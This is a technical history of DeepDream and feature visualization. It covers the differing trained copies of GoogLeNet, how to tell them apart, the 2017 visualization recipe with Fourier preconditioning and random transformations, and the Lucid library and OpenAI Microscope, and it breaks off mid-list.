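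All these techniques change an image by backpropagation through a fixed network. They differ in the values with which backpropagation begins.

| Technique | What a person chooses | Values at the start of backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | a photograph and a layer | each activation's current value |
| Caricaturization | a photograph and a layer | each activation's value in the original photograph |
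| Single-channel image | a channel | 1 for that channel, 0 for all others |
| Class image | a class | 1 for that class score, 0 for all others |
| Style transfer | a content picture and a style picture | the remaining mismatch with the two pictures |

### Dogs, buildings and the training data

Neither GoogLeNet's architecture nor the DeepDream objective specifies animals. If the animals come from the training photographs, a GoogLeNet trained on different photographs should produce something else. Researchers at MIT had trained one, Places205-GoogLeNet, on Places, a collection of photographs labeled by type of scene. When Mordvintsev and his co-authors ran DeepDream on this network, starting from pure noise, buildings filled the frame. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes the difference as dogs from ImageNet and arches and windows from Places.

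This is a good test because the design and the method stay the same while the photographs and their labels change. According to the notebook, the Places network produced many of the pictures in the original post, so DeepDream's famous images came from at least two sets of weights rather than from a single trained GoogLeNet. Other training sets gave equally distinct results. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he trained a network on album covers, with "skull" among its categories, and that it tended to turn faces into skulls.

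The dogs in DeepDream's images trace back to the 2012 ImageNet contest. The organizers chose most of the contest's 1,000 classes at random in its early years. In 2012 they replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test whether classifiers could tell very similar things apart, as Hawranke and Scherffig recount in an essay on DeepDream's dogs. With 120 breeds in total, about 12% of the training photographs showed dogs. The art organization Rhizome had made the connection earlier, in July 2015, with help from a discussion on Reddit.

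The number of dog photographs in ImageNet probably explains only part of why dogs appear so often in DeepDream images. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) notes that ImageNet also has many classes of household objects, yet few of them appear, and suggests that this is because they have little in common visually. A soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella share few parts, whereas all birds have eyes and beaks. Dogs account for many photographs, and their classes share eyes, ears and snouts. To separate 120 breeds, a network also needs channels that respond to fine differences between those parts. The DeepDream objective adds up activations across all channels, so a feature that many channels detect strongly influences the image. Nobody in 2015 tested this explanation by retraining GoogLeNet without the dog classes, and the Places comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of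 dog photographs from that of the need to tell breeds apart.

### How GoogLeNet spread with the code

The original post had 2,324 comments by the time the radio station KQED wrote about it in *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net*. The code let commenters try the technique themselves, but Caffe was an obstacle. In *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), a July 21 survey of the uptake, Tyka called Caffe "really quite tricky" to install, especially on Macs. Other programmers responded by making the software easier to use. Tyka listed seven websites that converted uploaded pictures, a Mac application, and Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

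Several of these tools came with GoogLeNet or told users to download it. *Dockerized deepdream* bundled Caffe, GoogLeNet and the DeepDream code. PyImageSearch's author released bat-country, a Python package that reduced the notebook to three lines of code. The first line gives the location of Caffe's GoogLeNet, and the installation instructions include a command to download it. *Generating Deep Dreams*, a how-to guide, tells readers to download the same file. *Easy to configure Python program that make use of Google's DeepDream* requires GoogLeNet and offers the Places network as an option.

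Users could choose another network, as the July 1 announcement mentions, and the notebook recommends the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection of trained networks. But AlexNet and VGG-16 have no layer named "inception_4c/output", the notebook's default. To switch to either network, a user had to find its files, choose one of its layers by name, and supply the average color of its training pictures. The Places network was easier to substitute because it used GoogLeNet's design and layer names. As a result, even many users who wanted something other than dogs stayed with GoogLeNet.

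In Business Insider's *Google released their AI dream code*, the programmer Samim Winiger said most people posting under the #deepdream hashtag were using the same network, which was why so many pictures contained similar "puppyslugs", hybrids of dog and slug. He stressed that many other networks existed. His observation fits the defaults in the tools, though he was not reporting a count.

Some people used other networks or training data. Tyka's survey links to side-by-side comparisons of different networks and to a version trained on cars, and he considered training on new data the best way to get more out of DeepDream. The group that 317070 writes about had its live stream running about a week before July 2, before Google released any code. They based their own program on the description in *Inceptionism* and on published research, wrote it with other software, and used VGG-16 as the network.

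## The different trained networks called GoogLeNet

The GoogLeNet file that DeepDream users downloaded in July 2015 was one of several trained networks with that name. Szegedy and colleagues' paper specifies an architecture, which consists of the layers, their widths and the connections between them. Anyone can train a network with that architecture, and each training run produces its own set of weights. Google's 2014 contest entry alone contained seven sets.

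A channel address such as 4c:447 identifies a specific feature detector only within one set of weights. OpenAI's *Microscope* introduces a website with images of every channel in several networks. It gives the example of a researcher who might speculate that 4c:447 detects cars using a wheel detector at 4b:373 and a window detector at 4b:237.

Module 4c stacks, in order, 128 channels from its 1-by-1 branch, 256 from its 3-by-3 branch, 64 from its 5-by-5 branch and 64 from its pooling branch. Numbering starts at zero, so channel 447 is the last channel of the 5-by-5 branch. The architecture determines this position, but it doesn't make the channel respond to cars. Swapping the weights of channels 446 and 447, along with the weights that the next layers apply to them, would not change the network's scores for any picture. The branch's 64 channels have about 10⁸⁹ such equivalent orders, and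 the order that training produces depends on the random starting weights. In another trained copy, the car detector may have a different number or may not exist.

Links to individual channels avoid this confusion. OpenAI explained their value in 2020 by asking, "which of the five versions of InceptionV1 are we talking about again?", but did not list the five versions.

### The copies and their makers

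The table lists the copies that matter most for visualization research.

| Copy | Who trained it | Software | Available | Main departures from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe | Sergio Guadarrama | Caffe | by mid-2015 | shorter training, fewer random changes to the photographs |
| Places | researchers at MIT | Caffe | by mid-2015 | photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet |
| TensorFlow (inception5h) | someone at Google | TensorFlow | by 2016 | different widths in two places |
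| TF-Slim | Google | TensorFlow | 2016 | batch normalization, no 5-by-5 filters |
| torchvision | probably Google, as for TF-Slim | PyTorch | 2019 | the same as TF-Slim |

The first DeepDream code used the Caffe copy. According to Caffe's website, Guadarrama trained it "almost exactly as described" in the paper. CK's *caffemodel2-bvlc-googlenet* (2017), which reproduces the notes that came with the network, lists the exceptions. Guadarrama did not randomly vary the lighting, scale or proportions of the training photographs, drew the starting weights from a different distribution, and used a faster schedule of 60 passes through the data instead of 250. With one crop per picture, the copy's top-5 error is 11.1%, about one percentage point worse than the paper's figure.

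Replicating GoogLeNet's original training exactly was probably impossible. Szegedy and colleagues changed how they sampled training pictures in the months before the contest, and they continued training some finished networks with new settings. They wrote that these changes made it hard to recommend a single best way to train such a network.

Google also published a reference network to accompany the paper. Its repository was online by October 2015, shortly before Google released TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks. The reference weights may be the ones Google then distributed for TensorFlow, but this is a guess, because the repository's description does not identify the training run.

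The TensorFlow copy comes in a file named inception5h.zip, which is downloaded by both TensorFlow's Android demonstration app and the DeepDream tutorial that Mordvintsev wrote for TensorFlow in 2016. The "5" in the name misled people. In CADL, a code library for a course on creative uses of deep learning, the download function has two options, "v3" and "v5", and "v5" fetches inception5h. When Subhash_Reddy posted *inception5h vs inception v4 what is 5h* on the programming forum Stack Overflow, someone replied that the network is equivalent to Inception V1. Another TensorFlow demonstration used a different file, inception_dec_2015.zip, identified only as "a Google Inception model".

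TF-Slim, a Google library for defining networks in TensorFlow, came with a collection of trained networks, including a version of GoogLeNet with batch normalization added. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, appears to contain the same weights in another format, since an older version of PyTorch's code describes the weights file as ported from TensorFlow. A note in the newer *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* instead attributes them to "the original paper", which does not contain weights.

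Parameter counts suggest that torchvision's network came from TF-Slim in particular. Torchvision uses 3-by-3 filters in the 5-by-5 branches, which is labeled a "known bug" in a code comment. The smaller filters remove 380,928 of the published design's 6,998,552 parameters. Batch normalization then replaces one bias with two parameters for each of the 7,280 convolutional channels, bringing the total to 6,624,904, the number PyTorch gives. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, lists 6.619 million parameters for the TF-Slim copy. That matches the 6,618,649 parameters the same design would have with 3-by-3 filters, one parameter per channel instead of two, and one extra class score. The two copies also have almost the same accuracy, with 69.78% of first guesses correct for torchvision and 69.81% for TF-Slim.

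Both copies also receive the same pixel values in the end. Suppose that p is a pixel's red value on a scale from 0 to 1. PyTorch users normally convert it to r = (p − 0.485) / 0.229 before giving it to a network. Torchvision's GoogLeNet then converts it again:

r · (0.229 / 0.5) + (0.485 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1

TF-Slim's copy takes pixel values from 0 to 255, subtracts 127.5 and divides by 127.5, which also gives 2p − 1, where p is the pixel value scaled to the range 0 to 1. Torchvision's second conversion makes sense if its weights were trained with TF-Slim's scaling.

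Researchers can check fewer findings on these two copies because they lack the 5-by-5 filters. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied whether similar features gather in the same branch of a module, and reported examples from the 5-by-5 branches of mixed4a to mixed4e. Torchvision's corresponding branches cover a smaller area, so a different result there would not refute the finding. PyTorch's developers cannot fix this just by changing the filter size in the code, because the trained filters have only nine weights per input channel instead of 25.

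*neural dream*, a DeepDream program for PyTorch, has separate definitions for the Caffe, Places and inception5h versions of GoogLeNet, and for one trained on cars.

### How to tell the copies apart

A researcher with an unlabeled copy can check its layer names, the pixel values it expects and the number of channels in module 4a.

| Copy | Name of module 4c | Expected pixel values | Channels in 4a |
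|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe | inception_4c/output | blue, green, red, with 104, 117 and 123 subtracted | 512 |
| TensorFlow (inception5h) | mixed4c | 117 subtracted from every color | 508 |
| TF-Slim | Mixed_4d | red, green, blue, scaled to between −1 and 1 | 512 |
| torchvision | inception4c | PyTorch's usual normalization | 512 |

The quickest way to tell the networks apart is by their layer names. In Caffe copies the names contain slashes, as in conv1/7x7_s2, the first layer in a configuration file from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory. The Places copy has the same layer names as the Caffe copy, but its class scores are for types of scene.

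TF-Slim's names are easy to misread because the pooling layers also have letters, so the first module after each pooling layer is "b" instead of "a". TF-Slim's Mixed_4c is therefore the paper's module 4b, and Mixed_4d is the paper's 4c. Confusing the two modules does not produce an error message, because both have 512 channels.

Wrong pixel values don't cause an error. OpenVINO's page for the Caffe copy of GoogLeNet specifies blue-green-red order, but most image software supplies red first. A program that doesn't reorder the channels gives the network pictures with red and blue swapped, and still gets class scores and activations.

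A network's channel count is harder to change by accident than its name. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a notebook that uses the TensorFlow copy, reports 59 convolutional layers with 7,548 channels. The published design has 57 convolutions with 7,280 channels, or 59 with 7,536 if the auxiliary classifiers are included, which is still 12 channels fewer than the notebook reports.

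The TensorFlow copy of GoogLeNet differs from the paper's design in two places. In mixed4a, the 3-by-3 branch has 204 channels instead of 208, so the module outputs 508 channels instead of 512. In mixed5a, the reduction before the 5-by-5 filters has 48 channels instead of 32. Together, these differences add 12 channels to the total (−4 + 16). An address such as mixed4a:510 therefore cannot refer to the TensorFlow copy, whose last channel in that layer is 507.

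### Where the Lucid weights came from

Most later research on GoogLeNet used the weights that came with Lucid, Google's free visualization library. Lucid's introductory tutorial loads them as "InceptionV1", which it describes as another name for GoogLeNet, but it does not say who trained them.

Lucid's main GoogLeNet is almost certainly the TensorFlow copy from Mordvintsev's 2016 tutorial. The layer names match, including the ending "_pre_relu" for values taken before the ReLU. Both versions also subtract 117 from every color value and have 508 channels in mixed4a. The channel count is the strongest evidence, because a new GoogLeNet built from the paper would have 512 channels in that module. Lucid also adds the suffix "_slim" to the names of networks copied from TF-Slim, such as InceptionV4_slim, and its main GoogLeNet has no such suffix.

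Lucent, an independent adaptation of Lucid for PyTorch, provides further evidence. It downloads this network as a file named inception5h.pth, and a comment in the code identifies it as the model from Lucid's examples. Comparing the weights in Lucid's file with those in inception5h.zip would settle the question.

The network's history before 2016 is much less clear, including who at Google trained it, when, and with what settings. Szegedy and colleagues trained their contest networks with DistBelief, Google's internal predecessor to TensorFlow. The TensorFlow copy could be one of those networks after conversion or the result of a later run. It has both auxiliary classifiers and no batch normalization, which would fit a network from 2014. The 508 channels in mixed4a fit less well, unless the paper's table differs slightly from the network that was trained. The Lucid weights therefore come from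 a Google-trained GoogLeNet, but it may not be the one that won the contest.

### Messy filters in the first layer

OpenAI researchers sorted the first 1,056 channels of the Lucid weights into families. In the first layer, they found the usual edge filters, known as Gabor filters, and color-contrast filters, but called them "messy" compared with those of other networks. The filters in the TF-Slim copy are crisper, and the two kinds are easier to separate.

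The researchers suspected that too little of the gradient had reached the early layers during training, but wrote that they had no way of knowing. They noted that GoogLeNet came before batch normalization and Adam, a method for adjusting the step size of each weight, were in common use. Szegedy and colleagues had added two auxiliary classifiers to prevent this problem, so if the researchers are right, the classifiers did not fully work.

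The comparison with TF-Slim fits this explanation but cannot confirm it. Besides using batch normalization, the TF-Slim copy has smaller filters in one branch of every module, and Google may have trained it with other settings. The Caffe copy would be a useful third case because it has no batch normalization and its training settings are public. If its first-layer filters were clean, the lack of batch normalization could not be the whole explanation.

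The GoogLeNet most studied in visualization research is therefore not typical, at least in its first layer. The first layer of the torchvision copy should have the cleaner filters of the TF-Slim version.

### One channel number and two networks in Lucent

The copies are easy to confuse, as Lucent's documentation shows. The quick-start example in Lucent's README imports "inceptionv1" from Lucent's collection, which loads the Lucid weights, and makes an image for "mixed4a:476". Lucid's tutorial uses the same channel for its first example.

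A longer Lucent tutorial also describes its network as "the InceptionV1 model (also known as GoogLeNet)", but it imports the network from torchvision and makes an image for "inception4a:476". This looks like the same channel as in the first example, with a slightly different layer name.

Channel 476 in the Lucid weights has no particular connection to channel 476 in torchvision's. Both belong to the pooling branch of module 4a, but the Lucid weights have four fewer channels before that branch, so channel 476 is the branch's 33rd channel in Lucid and its 29th in torchvision. Correcting for this shift would not match up equivalent channels, because the networks come from separate training runs and a channel's position within a branch is arbitrary.

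The tutorial's code works, and its author notes that any other image network would work too. The problem arises when someone compares the tutorial's picture with a published image of mixed4a:476, or looks up the channel in Microscope and applies the description found there to torchvision's network. The channel number exists in both networks, so the software gives no warning. To reproduce a result about the Lucid weights in Lucent, a researcher has to import the network from Lucent's own collection instead of torchvision.

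## From images of a whole layer to an image for every channel

A channel address such as mixed4a:476 is useful only to someone who knows what the channel responds to. DeepDream pictures could not show this, because every channel in the layer contributes to them. Mordvintsev addressed the problem in his 2016 TensorFlow notebook with a small change to the code. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a copy posted by izgzhen (2018), contains both versions. The DeepDream version maximizes the average of the squared activations across all of mixed4c. The other version maximizes the average activation of a single channel, number 139 of a reduction inside mixed4d. On the same photograph, the first adds hybrids of dog and slug, and the second adds flowers.

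Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert turned this into a general method in *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill in November 2017. The term "feature visualization" also refers to an image produced by activation maximization to show what a channel or other part of a network responds to.

### Choosing what to maximize

The table lists the main objectives. In it, a(p, c) is the activation of channel c at position p, and sₖ is the score of class k.

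| Objective | Quantity the program maximizes | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| One position | a(p, c) | one copy of the pattern |
| Channel | average of a(p, c) over all positions | copies of the pattern across the picture |
| Layer (DeepDream) | sum of a(p, c)² over all positions and channels | a mixture of whatever the layer already detects |
| Class score, before softmax | sₖ | an image of the class |
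| Class probability, after softmax | exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) | an image of the class, usually less clear |

Most images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. It repeats the pattern across the image because it weights every position equally. As *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains, nearly every pixel is then close to the center of some position's field of view. Optimizing for a single position often works better in later layers, where one pattern can be as large as the picture.

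Simonyan and colleagues had avoided class probabilities because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Suppose a network gives "pelican" a probability of 0.2 and "goose" 0.7. Raising the pelican score slightly increases the logarithm of the pelican probability by 0.8 times as much. Lowering the goose score by the same amount increases it by 0.7 times as much, so removing goose-like features is almost as effective as adding pelican-like ones. *Feature Visualization* also considers whether the images are poorer because the softmax function is hard to optimize through. A mathematically equivalent objective that is normally easier to optimize gave no better results, which is some evidence against this explanation.

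### Where the noise comes from

Single-channel images need constraints as much as class images do. Without constraints, the picture fills with high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next.

Part of the noise comes from layers that move their filters more than one pixel at a time, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Backpropagation computes a pixel's derivative by summing the contributions from every filter position that covers it. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel lies under two filter positions and the rest lie under one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The effect is milder in GoogLeNet's first layer, where the filters are seven pixels wide and also move by two, so a pixel away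 from the border lies under 9, 12 or 16 filter positions.

A grid can appear even when the filter covers every pixel equally. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2-by-2 filter that moves two pixels at a time, so it covers each pixel once. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. On a uniform picture, the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three, because each pixel is always multiplied by the same weight. Gradient ascent adds this grid to the picture at every step.

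Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise because it passes the derivative back only to the position that supplied the largest value. Odena and colleagues suspected this in 2016. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) tested it in ResNets by replacing max pooling with average pooling, and the gradients contained much less high-frequency content. *Feature Visualization* does not give a full explanation, but it notes a likely connection with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network.

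### Penalties, random transformations and learned priors

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi had used, does so explicitly. Blurring the picture after each step does so implicitly:

x(new) = (1 − k) · x + k · blur(x)

The number k sets the strength of the blur. Blurring hardly affects broad areas of color but almost erases differences between neighboring pixels, so it acts as a penalty that grows with frequency. It also weakens sharp edges, because they contain high frequencies too. Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) instead uses a filter that smooths noise while preserving edges, and shows the results for GoogLeNet classes such as tarantula and artichoke.

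VGG-S, which has only five convolutional layers, was easier to visualize with these methods than GoogLeNet. Audun Øygard's *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) visualized single units of VGG-S with a blur that gradually narrowed during the ascent, and many of the images were clear. Øygard counted about 50 units that detected dog-related features among the 512 in the last convolutional layer, but found only one that clearly detected cats. The same method on GoogLeNet's layer 4c gave more detailed but "psychedelic and unreal" images, some of them recognizable as DeepDream's puppyslugs. VGG-16 was harder still. Øygard suggested that each layer discards details such as pose, and that errors in guessing them accumulate over many layers. Better methods must account for much of the clarity of later GoogLeNet images.

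Random transformations take a different approach. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly, and the image has to activate the channel anyway. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write this as maximizing an average over transformations τ:

x* = arg max over x of the average of a(τ(x))

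A checkerboard pattern depends on exact alignment with the network's grid, so a pattern that raises the activation at one offset may lower it at another. DeepDream's jitter already used this effect. When Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position, the artifacts were severe. Moving the network at each step reduced them.

The strongest constraint is a learned prior, usually a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. The program searches over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. This gives the most photorealistic images, but a researcher can no longer tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. For this reason, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert avoided learned priors in their main images and instead used random transformations and a modified form of gradient ascent.

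### Changing the path but not the objective

That change began with the gradient in Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook, which splits it into frequency bands, from broad variations to fine detail, rescales every band to the same strength and adds them together again. This boosts the low frequencies, and ten steps at each picture size are enough for a smooth image. According to the contribution notes in *Feature Visualization*, Olah then reinterpreted the trick as gradient ascent in a different set of coordinates, which is called preconditioning in optimization.

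The principle takes only a few lines of algebra. Instead of adjusting the pixels x directly, the program adjusts another list of numbers, z, from which it calculates the pixels with a fixed, invertible matrix A:

x = A · z

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, where g = ∂a/∂x is the ordinary pixel gradient and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. A step of size ε in z therefore changes the pixels as follows:

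x(new) = x + ε · A · Aᵀ · g

Changing coordinates doesn't change the function a(x), so every picture has the same activation as before and every local maximum is in the same place. Only the direction of each step differs. It still leads uphill, because the activation initially rises at a rate proportional to the squared length of Aᵀg, which is positive unless g is zero.

If a two-pixel picture has a gradient of (3, −1) and the step size is 0.1, ordinary ascent changes the pixels by (0.3, −0.1). The picture can also be described by a shared part, in which both pixels rise together, and a contrast part, in which one rises as the other falls. If A gives the shared part twice the weight of the contrast part, the step applies that weight twice, once in A and once in Aᵀ, so the shared part moves four times as far as before and the pixels change by (0.6, 0.2). Both steps raise the activation, but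 the second brightens both pixels, while the first mainly adds contrast between them.

A Fourier basis extends this from two pixels to a full picture. It describes the picture as a sum of waves, from one broad wave across the frame to stripes that alternate at every pixel, and z holds the strength of each wave. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated if the correlations between pixels are the same everywhere in the picture. Broad waves are also much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so A gives each wave a weight that falls with its frequency.

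The code in *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021), adapted from Lucid, weights each wave by one divided by its frequency. In a picture 128 pixels wide, the broadest wave has 64 times the weight of the finest vertical stripes. With plain gradient ascent, that wave would move 64² = 4,096 times as far for an equal gradient. The 2017 method uses Adam, which makes the steps in z roughly equal regardless of gradient size, so the ratio is closer to 64. Fine stripes can still form if the gradient favors them over many steps, whereas a penalty would keep pushing against them.

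Colors need the same treatment, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training set and replaced the three colors with uncorrelated combinations. In the adapted code, the first combination is close to overall brightness. It has about 3.6 times the weight of the second, which contrasts red with blue, and 7.5 times that of the third, which contrasts green with the other two. Early changes to the image are therefore mostly in brightness, and garish colors take longer to build up. The code also keeps every color value within the displayable range.

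A channel's activation has many local maxima, and the route of the ascent determines which one the image approaches. Preconditioning changes that route, so it can do more than save time. The result also depends on where the program stops. *Feature Visualization* leaves open how much of the improvement comes from speed and how much from approaching a different maximum. Ordinary ascent was still improving slowly after very long runs, which suggests speed. But preconditioning seemed to reduce the noise even with all other constraints off.

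### The 2017 recipe and what it costs

For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps in these coordinates, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program transformed the picture in a fixed order:

1. It padded the picture by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. It shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels.
3. It resized the picture by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
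4. It rotated the picture by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifted the picture again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It cropped off the padding.

Lucid's introductory tutorial shows how these choices affect the activation. Its runs are shorter, at 512 steps, and its strongest set of transformations differs somewhat from the list above.

| Channel | Setting | Final activation |
|---|---|---|
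| mixed4a:476 | no transformations | 2,420 |
| mixed4a:476 | shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| mixed4a:476 | shifts, resizing and rotation | 1,196 |
| mixed4a:2 | ordinary pixels | 809 |
| mixed4a:2 | Fourier basis and decorrelated colors | 1,191 |

Shifts of only two pixels reduced channel 476's activation by almost a quarter, and the full set of transformations halved it. The image made without transformations achieves a higher activation, but much of that advantage depends on exact pixel alignment. With transformations, the pattern still excites the channel after a small shift, tilt or change of size, as an object in a photograph would. For channel 2, the Fourier basis raised the activation by 47% in the same number of steps, as one would expect if it speeds up optimization. Each figure is from a single run.

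These numbers do not measure whether people can interpret the images. The evidence in *Feature Visualization* that they can is a set of side-by-side pictures, all from GoogLeNet, so the settings may suit that network better than others. Fel and colleagues later found that the method fails on much deeper networks. Parts of the method are still used, and not only for classifiers. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) combines a Fourier basis with the same color method to design images that should excite chosen regions of the human brain.

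### The catalog of GoogLeNet's channels

Because the method used the same settings for every channel, Schubert could produce a complete catalog. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has images for every channel of the nine modules, a total of 5,484 channels in the Lucid weights. The table lists some examples from the appendix.

| Layer | What the images show |
|---|---|
| 3a | simple textures, repeated across the picture |
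| 3b | more complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | bookshelves, dog eyes, birds |
| 4b | billiard balls, buildings, trees against sky and ground |
| 4c | wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | snouts, snake heads, primates, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | mostly "nonsensical collages" |

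The images become much more complex at layer 4a, just after a pooling layer. The appendix recommends starting with 4c, DeepDream's default layer. From 4d onward, more channels respond to several things. Some of these combinations make visual sense. For example, one 4e channel responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes.

The method largely fails at 5b, the last module before the class scores. Some subjects are still identifiable, but usually only with dataset examples and several different images of the same channel. The appendix attributes this to the channels themselves, which no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. That can't be established from the images alone, because they would look much the same if the method itself worked poorly in late layers.

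For the other layers, the catalog let researchers describe thousands of GoogLeNet channels by what they detected instead of only by number. In its 2018 announcement, Google contrasted the uninformative statement that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with the statement that a floppy-ear detector fired. Mordvintsev had also published a gallery for VGG-16 in 2016, but the 2017 article and its appendix covered only GoogLeNet.

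### When one image is misleading

A single image shows only one way to activate a channel. The image for mixed4a:143 contains eyes and edges that curve downward, so a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked this by optimizing several images at once with a diversity term, which favors images that differ from one another.

The term borrows its measure of difference from style transfer. For each image, the program calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

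Gᵢⱼ = Σ over p of a(p, i) · a(p, j)

It then compares these tables between images and subtracts their similarity from the objective.

For mixed4a:143, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but they all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported the new interpretation, including a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. However, the diversity term can introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ. It also doesn't separate the variants cleanly. For example, the images for mixed5a:9, a ball detector, do not separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

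In other cases the additional images had no common theme. Those for mixed4e:55 show cats, foxes and car bodies, as do the dataset examples. This channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. No label describes it well, and a better image would not help. *Feature Visualization* concludes that single channels may be the wrong units for understanding a network, and considers combinations of channels instead. Random combinations often looked interpretable too, but less often than single channels.

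Nobody in 2017 knew how to find the right combinations. One later approach is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies it to GoogLeNet's early layers and gives examples of polysemantic channels that split into clearer features. One channel of conv2d1 separates into detectors for brightness gradients, color contrasts and complex edge patterns. The features still have to be visualized. In 2025, Bozoukov applied sparse autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e and visualized the features with Lucent's version of the 2017 method.

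## The Lucid model zoo and OpenAI Microscope

On March 6, 2018, Google released Lucid, a free library that implemented the 2017 method. Google described Lucid as building on DeepDream, and it could make both single-channel images and DeepDream-style art. In April 2020, OpenAI published Microscope, a website of images made with Lucid, where people could look at channels without running code. Both tools covered many networks, but GoogLeNet came with the most ready-made material, so it isn't obvious whether they encouraged researchers to try other networks or to stay with GoogLeNet.

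### How Lucid divides the work

DeepDream users had trouble installing Caffe, but Lucid's users didn't have to install anything, because its notebooks ran in Colab, Google's service for running Python code in a web browser. They could also turn on a free GPU, which greatly sped up the calculations. Lucid's README groups many of the notebooks by the Distill article they accompany, such as *Feature Visualization*. Readers who doubted a published image could make it again with different settings.

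Lucid splits every visualization into three parts that a user can change independently. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) lists them. The objective defines what the image should show, such as one channel or a whole layer. The parameterization defines how the image is represented, either as plain pixels or in the Fourier basis with decorrelated colors. The transforms are the changes, such as small shifts and rotations, that the result should withstand.

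With Lucid's default settings, two lines of code load GoogLeNet and a third makes an image for channel 476 of the layer mixed4a. Users can combine objectives by adding them. Lucid's tutorial makes one image for channel 476, one for channel 465 and one for the sum of the two objectives.

| Objective | Final value |
|---|---|
| mixed4a:476 | 1,151 |
| mixed4a:465 | 1,785 |
| mixed4a:476 + mixed4a:465 | 2,312 |

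The combined image reaches 79% of what the two separate images reach together (2,936), because a single picture has to excite both channels. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentage means little.

The division also makes changing networks easier than it was in the DeepDream notebook. The same objective, parameterization and transforms work on any network Lucid can load, and the user only has to supply a new layer name.

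### Twenty-seven networks, ready-made images for one

Version 0.3 of Lucid added a model zoo of 27 vision networks that users could load, inspect and visualize in the same way. According to Lucid's notebook for the zoo, people who study visualization techniques need to try them on several networks. The notebook's worked example visualizes channel 0 of one layer in InceptionV4, a later relative of GoogLeNet.

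Beginners were more likely to start with the tutorial, which uses only GoogLeNet. It suggests sixteen layers to try and links to images of every channel in the nine modules. Its installation command installs version 0.2.3, which came before the expanded zoo, so anyone who followed the tutorial exactly had GoogLeNet but not the full set of 27 networks. KDnuggets reprinted the same command in 2020.

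The ready-made images gave GoogLeNet a larger advantage. One of Lucid's notebooks builds a "semantic dictionary", which translates activations into pictures. It runs a photograph through GoogLeNet and lets the user point at any position in the photograph. The notebook then shows the four channels with the highest activations at that position, each with an image of what it detects and a bar for the strength of its activation. This requires an image for every channel in the layer. Lucid's developers supplied these images for GoogLeNet because making them "takes a few hours of GPU time", and told users of other networks to make their own.

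The supplied images cover modules 3a to 5a, which have 4,460 channels in the Lucid weights. ResNet-50 has more channels and takes more computation per run, so a full set for it would need very roughly nine times as much computation at the same image size and number of steps. A research group could manage that, but it was an obstacle for someone with only a free GPU and an afternoon.

### What Microscope contained

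Microscope removed this burden for a small group of networks, which OpenAI compared to the "model organisms" that biologists study in detail. The announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another, and news reports repeated the inconsistency. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) gives eight, while VentureBeat gives nine. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) gives eight in its own text but quotes "nine" from the Microscope website.

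Five of the networks can be identified. VentureBeat names AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2, and The Next Web adds a copy of AlexNet trained on Places. The fifth is VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares VGG-19's curve detectors with those of three other networks and links the examples to Microscope. The remaining three or four networks are uncertain. The two counts might differ because someone counted the two copies of AlexNet as one network, but this is a guess.

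A user chose a location in a network and then a technique for looking at it. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the website's comparison of the technique to a lens. Synced lists four kinds of material:

- feature visualizations, each made for a single channel
- DeepDream images
- dataset examples, cropped to the part that activates the channel
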